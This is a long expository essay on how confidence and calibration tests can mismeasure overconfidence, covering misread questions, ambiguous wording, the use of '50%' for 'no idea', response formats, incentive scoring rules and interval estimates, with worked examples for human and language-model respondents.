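Mata and Ferreira think many people never took in the critical sentence, and that this might explain why average confidence in wrong answers to such problems can reach 85% or even 91.5%. The change-spotting result fits that idea but doesn't establish it. Someone who reads "more than the ball" correctly but ignores it in the calculation has less reason to remember it than someone who uses it to solve the problem. Poor memory for the phrase could therefore result from using the wrong method.

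One weakness of the control wording is that removing "more than the ball" makes the sum easier as well as eliminating a chance to misread, so almost nobody gets the control wrong. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) wrote problems that require real calculation but have no tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when the fruit and a $6.71 cake cost $8.47 together. About 100 people solved an average of 2.44 of three such problems and 1.36 of three trick problems. Their confidence in wrong answers to the trick problems averaged 6.27 on a nine-point scale, clearly above the midpoint, but their confidence in wrong answers to the other problems was not. Few people made both kinds of error, and among those who did, the difference in confidence fell just short of statistical significance.

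Two of Mata's other studies compared the trick problems with general-knowledge quizzes of similar difficulty. In the first, 59 students thought they had solved an average of 2.41 of the three trick problems but had solved 1.86, an overestimate of 18 percentage points. On the ten-question quiz, they thought they had answered 5.92 questions correctly but had answered 6.64, an underestimate of 7 percentage points. The second study, with 90 students and a different quiz, had the same pattern. A general habit of giving high ratings would have raised both estimates, so the overconfidence must have something to do with the trick problems.

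People who fall for the trick also seem unaware that there is another possible answer. In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) gave the CRT to 86 undergraduates and asked what most others had answered. Of those who gave the tempting answer to all three problems, at least 96% expected most others to have done the same on each. They also overestimated their rank among the participants by 49 percentile points, while those who solved all three problems were about right. Mata cites an earlier study in which people sharply lowered their confidence when they saw the right answer presented merely as a possibility. People could be unaware of the alternative because they misread the sentence, or because they read it properly and never questioned the first number that came to mind.

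### Hints, warnings and the answer itself

Giving respondents help is another way to separate these explanations. Meyer and Frederick (2023) did this, and their abstract, quoted in Thingfinder's *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), reports 59 new studies with 72,310 participants. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces two of their versions of the bat-and-ball problem, in which the two items cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball. One version asks people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and the other tells them that it is.

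The $5 hint should help people who failed to check their answer more than people who misread the problem. Someone who read it correctly can confirm that a $105 bat and a $5 ball cost $110 together and differ by $100, but someone who thinks the bat costs $100 will get a total of only $105 and reject the hint. The version that states the answer is closer to a test of attention, because a respondent can pass it without understanding the problem.

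Warnings often fail too. Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of online participants stuck with "10 cents" after Meyer and Frederick told them it was wrong. Those who switched to the right answer had evidently been able to understand the question, even if they had skimmed it at first. Those who stuck with "10 cents" may have misread the question again, but Meyer and Frederick also found that many people kept that answer when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Misreading one phrase is a poor explanation for that, and so is lacking a reason to check, since the researchers had given them one.

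Byrd adds that in another of the experiments, most people seemed to reach 10 cents by subtracting, and that people often know how they got their answer. Most likely, some people miss the words "more than", some read them but subtract anyway, and some defend the result once they have it. The evidence falls well short of showing that misreading explains all of the confidence gap on this problem, or none of it.

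### Unclear meaning and unknown answers

The bat-and-ball problem has only one defensible reading, but the desert question arguably has two, and a respondent may be unsure which the evaluator meant. This uncertainty differs from not knowing the answer, although the two can look identical in the results.

Suppose a language model is asked the desert question 100 times and answers "the Sahara" 60 times and "Antarctica" 40 times. It may have the facts right but vary in what it takes "desert" to mean. Or it may always count polar deserts, as geographers do, and be unsure which desert is larger. To find out, the evaluator can ask two clarified questions, one about hot deserts only and one that includes polar deserts. If the model always answers "the Sahara" to the first and "Antarctica" to the second, the original variation came from the wording. If it still splits 60 to 40 on the second, it doesn't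 know which desert is larger.

Mixed cases need a measure. Entropy, in bits, measures how spread out a set of answers is, with 0 for complete agreement and 1 for an even split between two answers. With A for the answer and R for the reading,

H(A) = I(A; R) + H(A | R)

where H(A) is the total uncertainty, I(A; R) the part due to not knowing which reading applies, and H(A | R) the average uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. Let the model take "desert" to mean hot desert 60% of the time and always answer "the Sahara" when it does. In the other 40%, it answers "Antarctica" three times out of four and "the Arctic" once. The total is about 1.3 bits, of which 1.0 comes from the meaning of the question and 0.3 from ignorance of the answer. The calculation needs an estimate of how often the model adopts each reading, which the evaluator can't observe directly.

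A well-calibrated respondent allows for uncertainty about both what the question means and what the answer is. Their confidence in an answer should be the average of its chances of being right under each reading, weighted by how likely each reading is. For example, if the question asks for the largest desert, a respondent who is certain of the facts but thinks there is a 60% chance that the evaluator means hot deserts should give "the Sahara" 60%. If they never notice that the question could include polar deserts, they will say 100%.

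Whether that last respondent is overconfident depends on what the evaluation is for. They haven't overrated their knowledge of deserts, so the error isn't genuine miscalibration in the sense used here. But a confident answer to the wrong version of an ambiguous question still misleads the user who asked it, so it makes sense to report such errors separately instead of deleting them.

### Faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam

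The repair of Humanity's Last Exam provides evidence on how models' confidence responds to unclear questions. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions whose text reviewers had judged faulty. Mean confidence rose for every model, by 1.83 to 11.08 percentage points. Across the whole exam, where most questions stayed the same, it hardly changed and in some cases fell slightly.

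The faults included ambiguous or contradictory wording, false premises, missing conditions and garbled notation. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that no combination of the molecules could satisfy, so the reviewers had to correct the masses. In physics, 57% of the faults in question text were ambiguities, contradictions or gaps in the specification.

Models therefore seem to be somewhat less sure when a question is defective. The drop in confidence looks small compared with the effect on accuracy, which rose by 30 to 40 points on items with a repaired question or answer. The two figures cover different sets of items, so subtracting one from the other would not give the change in the confidence gap. Even so, a model whose confidence fell only a few points on questions it could hardly get right would look badly overconfident on them.

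Supplying a missing condition makes a question clearer, but it can also make it easier, and that alone might explain the rise in confidence. Rewriting sound questions to a similar extent would show how much rewording in general changes confidence. Comparing repairs that only fixed notation with repairs that added information would also help.

Zhai and colleagues suggest using low confidence to find defective questions. An average shift of two to eleven points is too small to identify individual defective questions, because confidence also falls when a sound question is hard. Low confidence could at most help reviewers decide which questions to read first.

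Defective wording was also less common than defective answers. Among the items that did not pass review unchanged, more than 92% of those in mathematics and biology had sound question text, compared with 73% in chemistry and 30% in physics. Reviewers marked the question text of most of the remaining physics items as uncertain rather than wrong. Misreading caused by bad wording is therefore unlikely to explain much of the miscalibration on the exam's mathematics and biology questions, but it could explain more in physics.

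### Testing how respondents read a question

The evaluator should record the answer and the confidence rating before asking the respondent to restate the question. Asking earlier would encourage more careful reading and change the behavior under test. Hiding the original text also helps, since a respondent who can see it may copy "$1.00 more than the ball" without having used the phrase to work out the answer.

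Memory tests can show how people understood a problem without asking them to restate it. Gros (2024) had adults solve word problems and then, without warning, either recall them or spot changes in their sentences. Each problem had an unstated mathematical relationship that solvers could infer only if they pictured the quantities as positions in an order, such as floors of a building. People who included the relationship in their recall had probably understood the problem that way.

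A short follow-up question can also check understanding. For the bat-and-ball problem, the evaluator could ask what the bat would cost if the ball cost 20 cents. Someone who read the sentence correctly will say $1.20, and someone who read it as "the bat costs $1.00" will say $1.00. With language models, this works better than asking for a restatement, because a model can repeat a sentence accurately even if it misread it when answering. The evaluator should ask the follow-up in the same conversation as the answer, because a fresh attempt might produce a different reading. Even then, the follow-up may prompt a model that misread the question to reread it correctly.

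The next step is to test two alternative wordings on other respondents, preferably in separate groups, because people who see more than one version may notice the difference. One wording should keep the arithmetic but state the relationship more plainly, for example "the bat's price is the ball's price plus $1.00". The other is the usual control, in which the bat simply costs $1.00. It is also sensible to change the objects and prices, especially for models whose training data probably included the original problem. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* used a postcard and a pen instead of the bat and ball to make the problem harder to recognize.

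Finally, the evaluator scores the answers under each plausible reading, having written down the readings and their correct answers beforehand. Here is how the results might look with 100 respondents per wording, using invented figures:

| Wording and scoring | Mean confidence | Share right | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the evaluator meant it | 90% | 40% | +50 |
| Standard, as each respondent read it | 90% | 55% | +35 |
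| Standard, right under either reading | 90% | 100% | −10 |
| Plainer wording, same arithmetic | 88% | 58% | +30 |
| Control, "the bat costs $1.00" | 96% | 98% | −2 |

In this example, 60 people answered "10 cents", and the follow-up question showed that 15 of them thought the bat cost $1.00. Counting those 15 as right lowers the gap between confidence and accuracy from 50 points to 35. The other 45 understood the sentence and still got the answer wrong, so their overconfidence is genuine. Accepting any answer that is right under either reading would also count those 45 as right, and would make a badly overconfident group look underconfident.

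The plainer wording lowers the gap by 20 points, which gives a second estimate of the effect of misreading. That may be too high, because "plus $1.00" can also nudge people toward the right calculation. The 15 points from the follow-up may be too low, because some people will have read the sentence properly only when they reached the follow-up. Misreading probably accounts for between 15 and 20 points of the gap.

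A small gap on the control doesn't prove that people are well calibrated on harder questions. Respondents got 98% of the control answers right, so the gap would be only two points even if they all claimed to be certain.

One item is also too little evidence. With 100 people in each group, the 18-point difference in accuracy between the standard and plainer wordings has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. To estimate how much misreading contributes to the gap on a whole test, an evaluator needs to repeat the comparison on many items, including ones nobody suspects of being unclear.

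## Checking how people read percentages and payment rules

Correcting the scoring and the misread questions cut the gap in the running example from 13 points to two. Even those two points may not come from miscalibrated beliefs, because the respondent still had to turn each belief into a number. Some people write "50%" without meaning a 50% chance, and some adjust their answers because of how the evaluator pays them.

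### Fifty percent as "no idea"

When surveys ask people to estimate the probability of an unlikely event, such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many answer exactly 50%. In two studies reported in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found this excess when people could write any number, but not when the response scale showed explicit options. They concluded that some people had written "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea.

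A few such answers can badly distort an average. Suppose 80% of respondents put the chance of an event at 5%, and the other 20% write 50 because they have no idea. The mean is then

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 50% = 14%

which makes the group look almost three times as worried as most of its members are. The median is still 5%, so a large difference between the mean and the median is a cheap warning sign.

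When respondents write 50% to mean "I'm guessing", the effect on their measured calibration depends on how likely a guess is to be right. On a two-option question, 50% is the correct confidence for a pure guess. On a ten-option question, a pure guess is right only 10% of the time. Suppose a respondent knowingly guesses on 20 of 100 ten-option questions and writes 50% each time. They will get about two of the 20 right, so these answers contribute 10 points to average confidence but only about 2 to accuracy, adding about 8 points to the confidence gap.

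In a 2000 study of adolescents and adults, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and two colleagues found that people gave 50 as an answer more often when asked about the risk to one person than when asked about a percentage of a population. Children and people with weaker number skills also gave it more often. Confidence questions nearly always ask about a single answer, so their wording is the kind more likely to produce extra 50s.

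In 2002, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published two procedures for correcting data already collected with an open response format. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50 on a scale with visible numbers, then spread the surplus 50s over the rest of the distribution. In the example above, suppose 4% of people would have chosen 50 on that scale. Moving the surplus 16% to 5%, with everyone else, gives a mean of 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 5 = 6.8%.

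This assumes that the people with no idea would otherwise have answered like everyone else, but they may well know less. The repair also corrects only a group's distribution. It can't identify which individuals meant 50 literally, so it won't fix a calibration curve, which pairs each rating with its own answer. Showing the scale from the start is safer.

The type of scale seems to make a small difference too. Maffioli and Mohanan (2018), in *Touching beliefs*, randomly assigned 300 adults in six Indian villages to express probabilities either by counting out 20 beans or by moving a touchscreen slider, with pictures that grew and shrank as the slider moved. The two groups' answers were very similar overall, but the slider produced slightly fewer answers at 50% and other popular values.

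Their survey also included simple checks that would suit almost any confidence test. They asked for the chance that the Ganges would dry up the next day, which should be close to zero, and the chance that Diwali would be a public holiday the next year, which should be close to 100%. They also asked people how likely they were to go to the market within two days and within two weeks. Anyone who gives the shorter period the higher chance is not using the numbers as probabilities.

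### Percentages against frequencies

Some researchers ask for frequencies, such as how many times in 100 something will happen, instead of percentages. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, compared the two formats among hikers, climbers and skiers who use Scotland's avalanche forecasts. In one part of the survey, people estimated how likely a person crossing a steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each of five danger levels. They were randomly assigned to answer as a percentage chance, a number of slopes out of 100, or a number of days out of 100.

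At the lowest danger level, both frequency formats produced lower estimates than the percentage format. At the next level, only the frequency format with days produced clearly lower estimates, and at higher levels the formats did not differ detectably. No format brought people's estimates close to the likely truth. At the middle level, "considerable", the average estimate was 46%, while an earlier risk analysis had put the real chance on a fresh slope at 1% or less.

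The format mattered more in another part of the survey, which asked what "likely" means in an avalanche forecast. Of those who answered with a number of slopes out of 100, 54% put "likely" at 50 or below, compared with 18% of those who gave a percentage chance and 16% of those who rated their certainty from 0 to 100. Based on the published averages, the mean was about 50 for the slopes format and 64 for the other two combined, a 14-point difference that is larger than the gap in the running example.

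Ebert and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to rare and severe events. The wording could also be responsible, because "how many avalanches there will be out of 100 slopes" arguably describes a whole mountainside, whereas a percentage chance describes one slope. The percentage and certainty formats gave similar answers, which may be the more useful result for confidence evaluations because evaluators use both wordings, often without distinguishing them.

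A frequency question can also be harder to answer than it looks. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, by the economist Paul Healy, compares asking what percentage of people cooperated in an experiment with asking how likely it is that one randomly chosen person did. Someone unsure of the percentage has to decide whether to report the most likely value, the median or the average. The question about one person has a single probability as its answer, so Healy recommends it. By the same reasoning, "how likely is this answer to be right?" is clearer than "how many of 100 answers like this would be right?", which leaves the respondent to decide what "like this" means.

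### How the number of categories shifts answers

People may be drawn to 50% because they tend to start from an equal split between whatever categories a question offers. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked roughly 100 people how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Some gave the chance of ranking first or not, where an equal split is 50%, while others divided 100% among all four ranks, where it is 25%. The payment rule was the same for everyone.

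People gave themselves an average 38% chance of being first in the two-category format and 22% in the four-category format. The true average has to be 25%, so the first format showed strong overconfidence and the second showed none. Sports bettors similarly gave a team an average 46% chance of winning in one format and 38% in another.

Zihlmann models each report as a mixture of the person's belief and the equal split:

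report = (1 − α) × belief + α × equal split

where α is the weight on the equal split. If α and the average belief are the same in both groups, the equal split must account for the whole difference between their reports. Then α = (38 − 22)/(50 − 25) = 0.64, and the average belief is (38 − 0.64 × 50)/0.36, or about 17%. On this estimate, the participants were underconfident by about eight points.

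The other group's answers also give 17%, but only because the calculation forces the two to agree. A more serious problem is that listing all four ranks may change the belief itself, by making people think about the ways they could fail to come first. Zihlmann does find that the adjusted figures predict outcomes and people's own choices better than the raw reports do, which supports the correction. Whether or not 17% is right, an evaluator who has used only one format can't be sure whether a modest confidence gap is positive or negative.

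### How the binarized scoring rule works

Economists usually pay people for accurate probabilities, hoping they will think harder and report what they believe. The older quadratic scoring rule pays more money the closer the report is to what happens. But people who dislike risk can make their pay more predictable by reporting a probability closer to 50% than their actual belief. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this problem by fixing the prizes and letting the report affect only the chance of winning the larger one.

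In a common version, the prize is $8 or nothing. For a confidence question, the respondent reports a probability q that their answer is right, and a computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the answer is right, the respondent wins when q is above the smaller number. If the answer is wrong, they win when q is below the larger one. Both numbers are above q with probability (1 − q)², so a right answer wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)². Similarly, a wrong answer wins with probability 1 − q².

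A respondent who believes the answer has a probability p of being right therefore has an overall chance of winning of

W(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²)

The slope of this function is 2(p − q). It is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the chance of winning is highest at q = p. A report that misses the belief lowers the chance of winning by exactly (p − q)². For someone whose true belief is 80%, the options are:

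| Report | Chance of winning if right | Chance of winning if wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Attitudes to risk don't matter, because there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers a higher chance of the prize. But the respondent has to combine the two middle columns, weighting each by how likely it is, and the table shows why they might fail to. Moving from 80% to 70% gives up five points in one column and gains 15 in the other, which looks like an improvement to anyone who forgets that the first column is four times as likely to apply. The mistake also lowers the overall chance of winning by only one point, worth 8 cents.

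Changing the formula cannot remove this temptation. Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, that any rule that makes 80% the best report for someone who believes 80% must offer about four points in the unlikely case for each point given up in the likely one. Otherwise, the respondent would do better by reporting a different percentage.

### Asking for a probability that people already know

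Researchers normally can't tell whether a payment rule has distorted someone's report, because they don't know what that person believes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling people the probability and then asking them to report it.

The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the screen stated the chance of red, such as eight in ten. Participants then reported the chance that the computer had chosen the red urn. This took no knowledge or calculation, so the researchers call any answer other than the stated chance a false report.

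All participants heard that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning $8. In one group of 60, the screen also showed the chances of winning that went with each possible report, and participants saw their chances again after each round. Another 60 received none of these figures. The two groups did very differently:

| | With payment figures | Without payment figures |
|---|---|---|
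| False reports, all rounds | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the stated chance was 50% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports at 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Reports between the stated chance and 50% | 28.3% | 5.8% |

The last row covers only rounds where the stated chance was not 50%. Accurate information about the payments doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports were toward the middle of the scale. In the group given payment figures, false reports differed from the stated chance by an average of 17 points, so they were not just misclicks.

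Several more groups helped explain the effect. One group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any report, which lowered the rate of false reports to 32.5% and ended the pull toward 50%. Another group started without the payment figures but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. One participant explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had chosen.

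Danz and colleagues use these comparisons to separate the causes of false reports away from 50%. The group without payment figures still had a false-report rate of 20.3%, so about 38% of the 52.8% rate seems to come from the task itself, for example from confusion. The calculator removed about another 25%, which they attribute to trouble combining the two chances of winning. The remaining 37% came from something else about the payments, perhaps a wish to be safe whichever urn came up.

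A separate test of the payments gave 162 people a choice between 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as the scoring rule. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, and participants knew that the red one would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. The task did not mention beliefs. Most people failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair closer to the middle of the scale than the best one, and 20% chose one closer to the near end. Unlike participants in the main experiment, these people were not told how to do best, so the result shows that people prefer the same kind of hedging even without guidance.

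The pull toward 50% can easily be mistaken for miscalibration. Danz and colleagues estimate that it moves reports about 29% of the way to 50% when the stated chance is 20% or 80%. Someone who knows they are right 80% of the time would then report about 71% on average and look underconfident by nine points. On questions where they know they are right 20% of the time, they would report about 29% and look overconfident by nine points.

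Showing people the payment figures may also hide real differences. In a further experiment, Danz and colleagues had 147 students compete at adding numbers, then report how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Without the payment figures, men gave themselves a chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had done equally well. With the figures, the difference was four points and no longer statistically significant. But the drop from 15 to four has a standard error of about eight points, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the payment figures caused it.

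### Fewer false reports in another laboratory

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the middle. Because they used the same participants, they couldn't show whether it would appear in other people. In the trial registration *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) planned a new test with 140 people, using UK National Lottery odds, but recruited only eight.

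Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* presents the main challenge. Participants at Ohio State University answered questions alone and in pairs, and the researchers could read the pairs' chat discussions. One question described a jar in which 12 of 20 balls were red. Under the binarized scoring rule, with the payments displayed, only 3% of people working alone gave an answer other than 60%. On a coin flip, 15% gave an answer other than 50%. Participants who saw no payment figures did about equally well, with error rates of 8% on the jar question and 6% on the coin flip.

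The chats contained little scheming. Of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule, eight departed at least once from a belief they had stated, compared with three of 61 under the alternative rule that Healy and Kagel prefer. More pairs played with the payment calculator, mostly when they didn't know the answer. One pair discussed whether university students knew the capital of Australia. One member, who had said 90, asked whether to go higher. The partner agreed, and after considering 95 they chose 100 because it seemed to give them a better chance of winning.

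Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen used in Pittsburgh affected the results. Participants answered by clicking on a slider, which makes an exact answer harder, and the chances of winning shown below it changed as they moved the marker. The slider alone can't explain the results, since the group without payment figures used it too. When Danz and colleagues allowed errors of up to five points, the group with payment figures still had a false-report rate of 40.6% away from 50%. The changing figures are a more likely cause, because they may have drawn attention away from the stated chance.

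The choice of questions may also matter. Healy and Kagel's two simplest questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little or no room for a pull toward 50%. The Pittsburgh effect was strongest at 20% and 80%.

Healy and Kagel also tried a deliberately bad rule, under which a report of q pays with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Anyone who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%. Even so, 90% of people working alone reported 60% for the jar. Most people seem to repeat a probability they know unless something on the screen leads them to report something else. Healy and Kagel's result is therefore weaker evidence for the binarized rule than it first appears, because people were almost as accurate under a rule that rewards exaggeration.

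Healy and Kagel recommend a price list as the payment rule. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between winning $8 if the answer is right and winning $8 with a fixed chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The respondent names the row where they would switch to the fixed chance, and the computer draws one row to count. Someone who believes 80% but reports 70% would get a fixed chance of 71% to 79% in nine rows where they would rather have bet on their answer. People only have to compare two options in each row to see that honesty is best, without combining any probabilities. The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting is smaller. That ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by about half a point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

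Both sides give similar practical advice. Healy would describe the price list in the instructions, keep it off the screen where people answer, and have them type a number. Danz and colleagues tested something close to this for the binarized rule, describing the random draws in words without stating the chances of winning. False reports fell to 24.5%, close to the rate with no description. They are uneasy about this remedy, though, because a payment rule shouldn't work best when people don't understand it.

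It is unclear whether paying for accuracy helps much. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and two complex payment rules, including the binarized one, when online participants reported probabilities they could learn from the task. Participants also took the least time under the flat fee. But these questions require little thought, so the result doesn't show whether paying for accuracy makes people work harder on difficult ones.

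### Running a known-probability test

An evaluator can add the Pittsburgh method to almost any confidence test. The added items should use the same wording, scale and payment as the real ones, except that the respondent knows the probability. One item might read, "A box holds 20 cards. Sixteen have the right answer to a question and four have a wrong one. You draw one card without looking. How confident are you that it has the right answer?" Any answer other than 80% is a reporting error, since the respondent doesn't have to remember a fact or form a belief.

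The stated probabilities should cover the range that respondents use in the real test. If respondents give 100% confidence for half of their real answers, as in the running example, the evaluator needs items at 90%, 95% and 98%. Items at 50% are the least informative, because someone drawn to the middle of the scale will get them right. At each level, the evaluator should record the number of exact reports and the average signed error. Errors may be random if reports are too high as often as they are too low, but errors mostly toward 50% suggest a problem with the scale or the payment.

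The evaluator can find out which by showing the payment figures to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. If the pull toward 50% appears only in the group that sees the figures, removing them should eliminate it. If it appears in both groups, the evaluator can try a different scale.

Asking people whether they answered honestly is a poor check. In the Pittsburgh group that saw the payment figures, 70% agreed afterward that they had always reported their most accurate guess, but only 15% had given the stated probability in all ten rounds.

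A respondent who passes may still misuse the scale on real questions, where there is no number on the screen to copy. Danz and colleagues found some evidence of this. After the first report in each round, participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to use judgment to revise their estimates. Among those with payment figures, 33% of revised reports were more than 15 points from the correct value, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other groups. Where the correct value was well away from both 50% and the ends of the scale, 11.6% of their reports were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without figures. The distortion therefore carries over to beliefs people form themselves, although the effect on overall accuracy is smaller.

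The test also can't detect people who write 50 to mean "no idea", because it gives them the probability. For that, the evaluator needs a question where respondents don't know the answer but can work out their chance of being right. For example, they could guess which of ten closed boxes holds a coin and rate their confidence in the guess. The right answer is 10%, and anyone who writes 50% probably means "no idea".

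Respondents may also fail an item they understand. Healy and Kagel warn that very easy questions can make people suspicious and lead them to look for a trick or doubt that the draw is fair. Using a physical draw or letting respondents see the cards before shuffling can help. Mixing these items in with the others, instead of presenting them together at the start, also makes them seem less like tricks.

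The results can then put a rough limit on how much of the gap comes from reporting. Suppose the respondent in the running example writes 100% when the stated chance is 98%, but gives exact answers at 95% and below. The 50 real answers at 100% confidence may then include beliefs of 98%. If all of them do, the respondent's mean belief is 84% instead of 85%, and the remaining gap shrinks from two points to one. If the respondent was completely certain of all 50, the gap stays at two. The known-probability items don't show which case is true, so the evaluator should report a remaining gap of one to two points.

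## Checking what people mean by a 90% interval

In the tests so far, the respondent has chosen the confidence level, such as 85% for an answer. In an interval question, the evaluator sets the confidence level and the respondent supplies a range, as in "How long is the Nile? Give a low and a high figure so that you are 90% certain the true length lies between them." A well-calibrated person's ranges should miss the true value on about one question in ten. In most experiments, people's ranges miss it on four to six in ten, so their confidence gap is 30 to 50 points.

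Gaps that large are unusual when people choose between two answers. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed experiments with questions such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. They found very little evidence of a real bias toward overconfidence, and attributed most of the apparent bias to random error and the choice of questions. Two-option tests also tend to show underconfidence once people get more than about 75% of the answers right, whereas interval tests that ask for a high confidence level almost never show it.

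Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. On a test with 90% intervals, underconfidence can't exceed 10 points, because the hit rate can't exceed 100%, while overconfidence can reach 90 points. On a two-option test where people get 75% right and give confidence between 50% and 100%, the limit is 25 points in either direction.

Interval questions are also harder for people who know little. On a two-choice question, someone who knows nothing about Zambia can guess, write 50% and be perfectly calibrated. To give a good 90% interval for Zambia's population, the same person has to know how far wrong they might be.

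In 2007 Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed that people give overly narrow ranges because they recall a handful of similar cases and treat the spread of those cases as the spread of all of them. The range from the lowest to the highest of n randomly chosen values covers, on average, (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the whole distribution. Someone who remembers four comparable rivers and gives the range of their lengths would cover only 60% on average. Small samples don't bias proportions in this way, so confidence in two-option answers would not be affected. *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, which tests this model against a rival, still describes the causes of overly narrow ranges as unclear.

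If small samples cause the miscalibration, it is genuine, because people believe their ranges are 90% intervals and are wrong. Alternatively, people may never have meant their ranges as 90% intervals.

### Whether people take in the requested level

Anyone who takes the percentages literally has to give a much wider range for 90% than for 50%. If their beliefs follow a normal curve, the range should extend 0.67 standard deviations either side of the middle at 50%, 1.04 at 70% and 1.64 at 90%, so a 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% interval.

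Across five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people gave intervals of about the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence, in numbers or in words. When asked how confident they were in their 90% intervals, people could give answers of 50% or less. Hit rates were lower still, so some overconfidence remained, but much less than the comparison with 90% implies. For example, someone who is 50% sure of their intervals and right 40% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points, whereas comparing their hit rate with 90% would give a gap of 50.

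Other researchers found no statistically detectable difference in width between 75% and 99% intervals. On a normal curve, the 99% interval should be more than twice as wide.

If people give equally wide ranges whatever confidence level is requested, the gap between that level and their hit rate depends mostly on which level the evaluator chooses. Suppose their ranges contain the truth 70% of the time. They will look overconfident by 20 points at 90%, calibrated at 70%, and underconfident by 20 points at 50%. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that Budescu and Du found this pattern in 2007, with 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants were still overconfident at 50%, though less so, which suggests that the hit rate of people's preferred ranges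 varies with the questions.

Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, varied the requested confidence level and measured how confident people felt about the intervals they gave. This confidence did not change with the requested level, but it differed greatly from person to person. The usual score is calculated as if everyone were 90% confident, so it misses these differences. Suppose two people each give intervals that contain the true value half the time, but one expected to be right 55% of the time and the other 85%. The usual score gives both a gap of 40 points, but the actual gaps are 5 and 35.

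Overconfidence was moderate and consistent when measured against the confidence people felt. The two measures agreed only to a limited extent and were related to different personal characteristics. An evaluator who ranks people by the usual score may therefore be ranking them partly by how they read the instruction.

In *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003) tried several changes to the task, including asking people how often their intervals were right, asking the same about their peers' intervals, and paying them. Frequency questions and payment together cut measured overconfidence by about 65%, which would reduce a 45-point gap to about 16 points. The researchers concluded that much of the overconfidence is an artifact of the response format and that people are deeply averse to setting broad intervals.

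The 65% is an upper estimate of how much comes from misreading the request. Payment may lead people to think harder about the questions, which would change their beliefs. Asking for a count may also lower people's estimates for reasons unrelated to the intervals, since they may judge a set of answers more soberly than each answer on its own. But people seem to doubt their own intervals. In one experiment, participants gave ten 90% intervals each and thought, on average, that about six contained the truth. If the small-sample account were the whole explanation, they should have said nine.

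### One range or two separate bounds

An evaluator can get the same interval by asking for each bound separately. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared the two formats in 2004. In one, people gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the true value. In the other, they gave a low figure that they were 90% sure was below the truth and, separately, a high figure that they were 90% sure was above it. Both formats should leave a 10% chance at each end. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%, so the shortfall from 80% fell from 41 percentage points to 23.

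Teigen and Jørgensen asked some people only for a lower bound and others only for an upper one. Together, these bounds formed a wider interval than people gave when asked for both. Asking for improbably low and improbably high values also widened the intervals. These requests make people think about which values to exclude, rather than which to include, as they do when asked for a range.

Not all of the 18-point improvement can be counted as misreading, because the second format may also have given people better beliefs. Soll and Klayman suggested that people search their memory separately for each bound and so find more evidence. If that is right, the single ranges were too narrow partly because of genuine overconfidence.

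Asking people how many of their intervals they expect to contain the true answer could help decide between these explanations. If people misread the request for a range, those who give single ranges should expect few of their intervals to be right, and those who give separate bounds should expect more. The gap between the expected and actual number right should be similar in both groups. If giving separate bounds improves people's beliefs, the gap should be smaller for those who give them.

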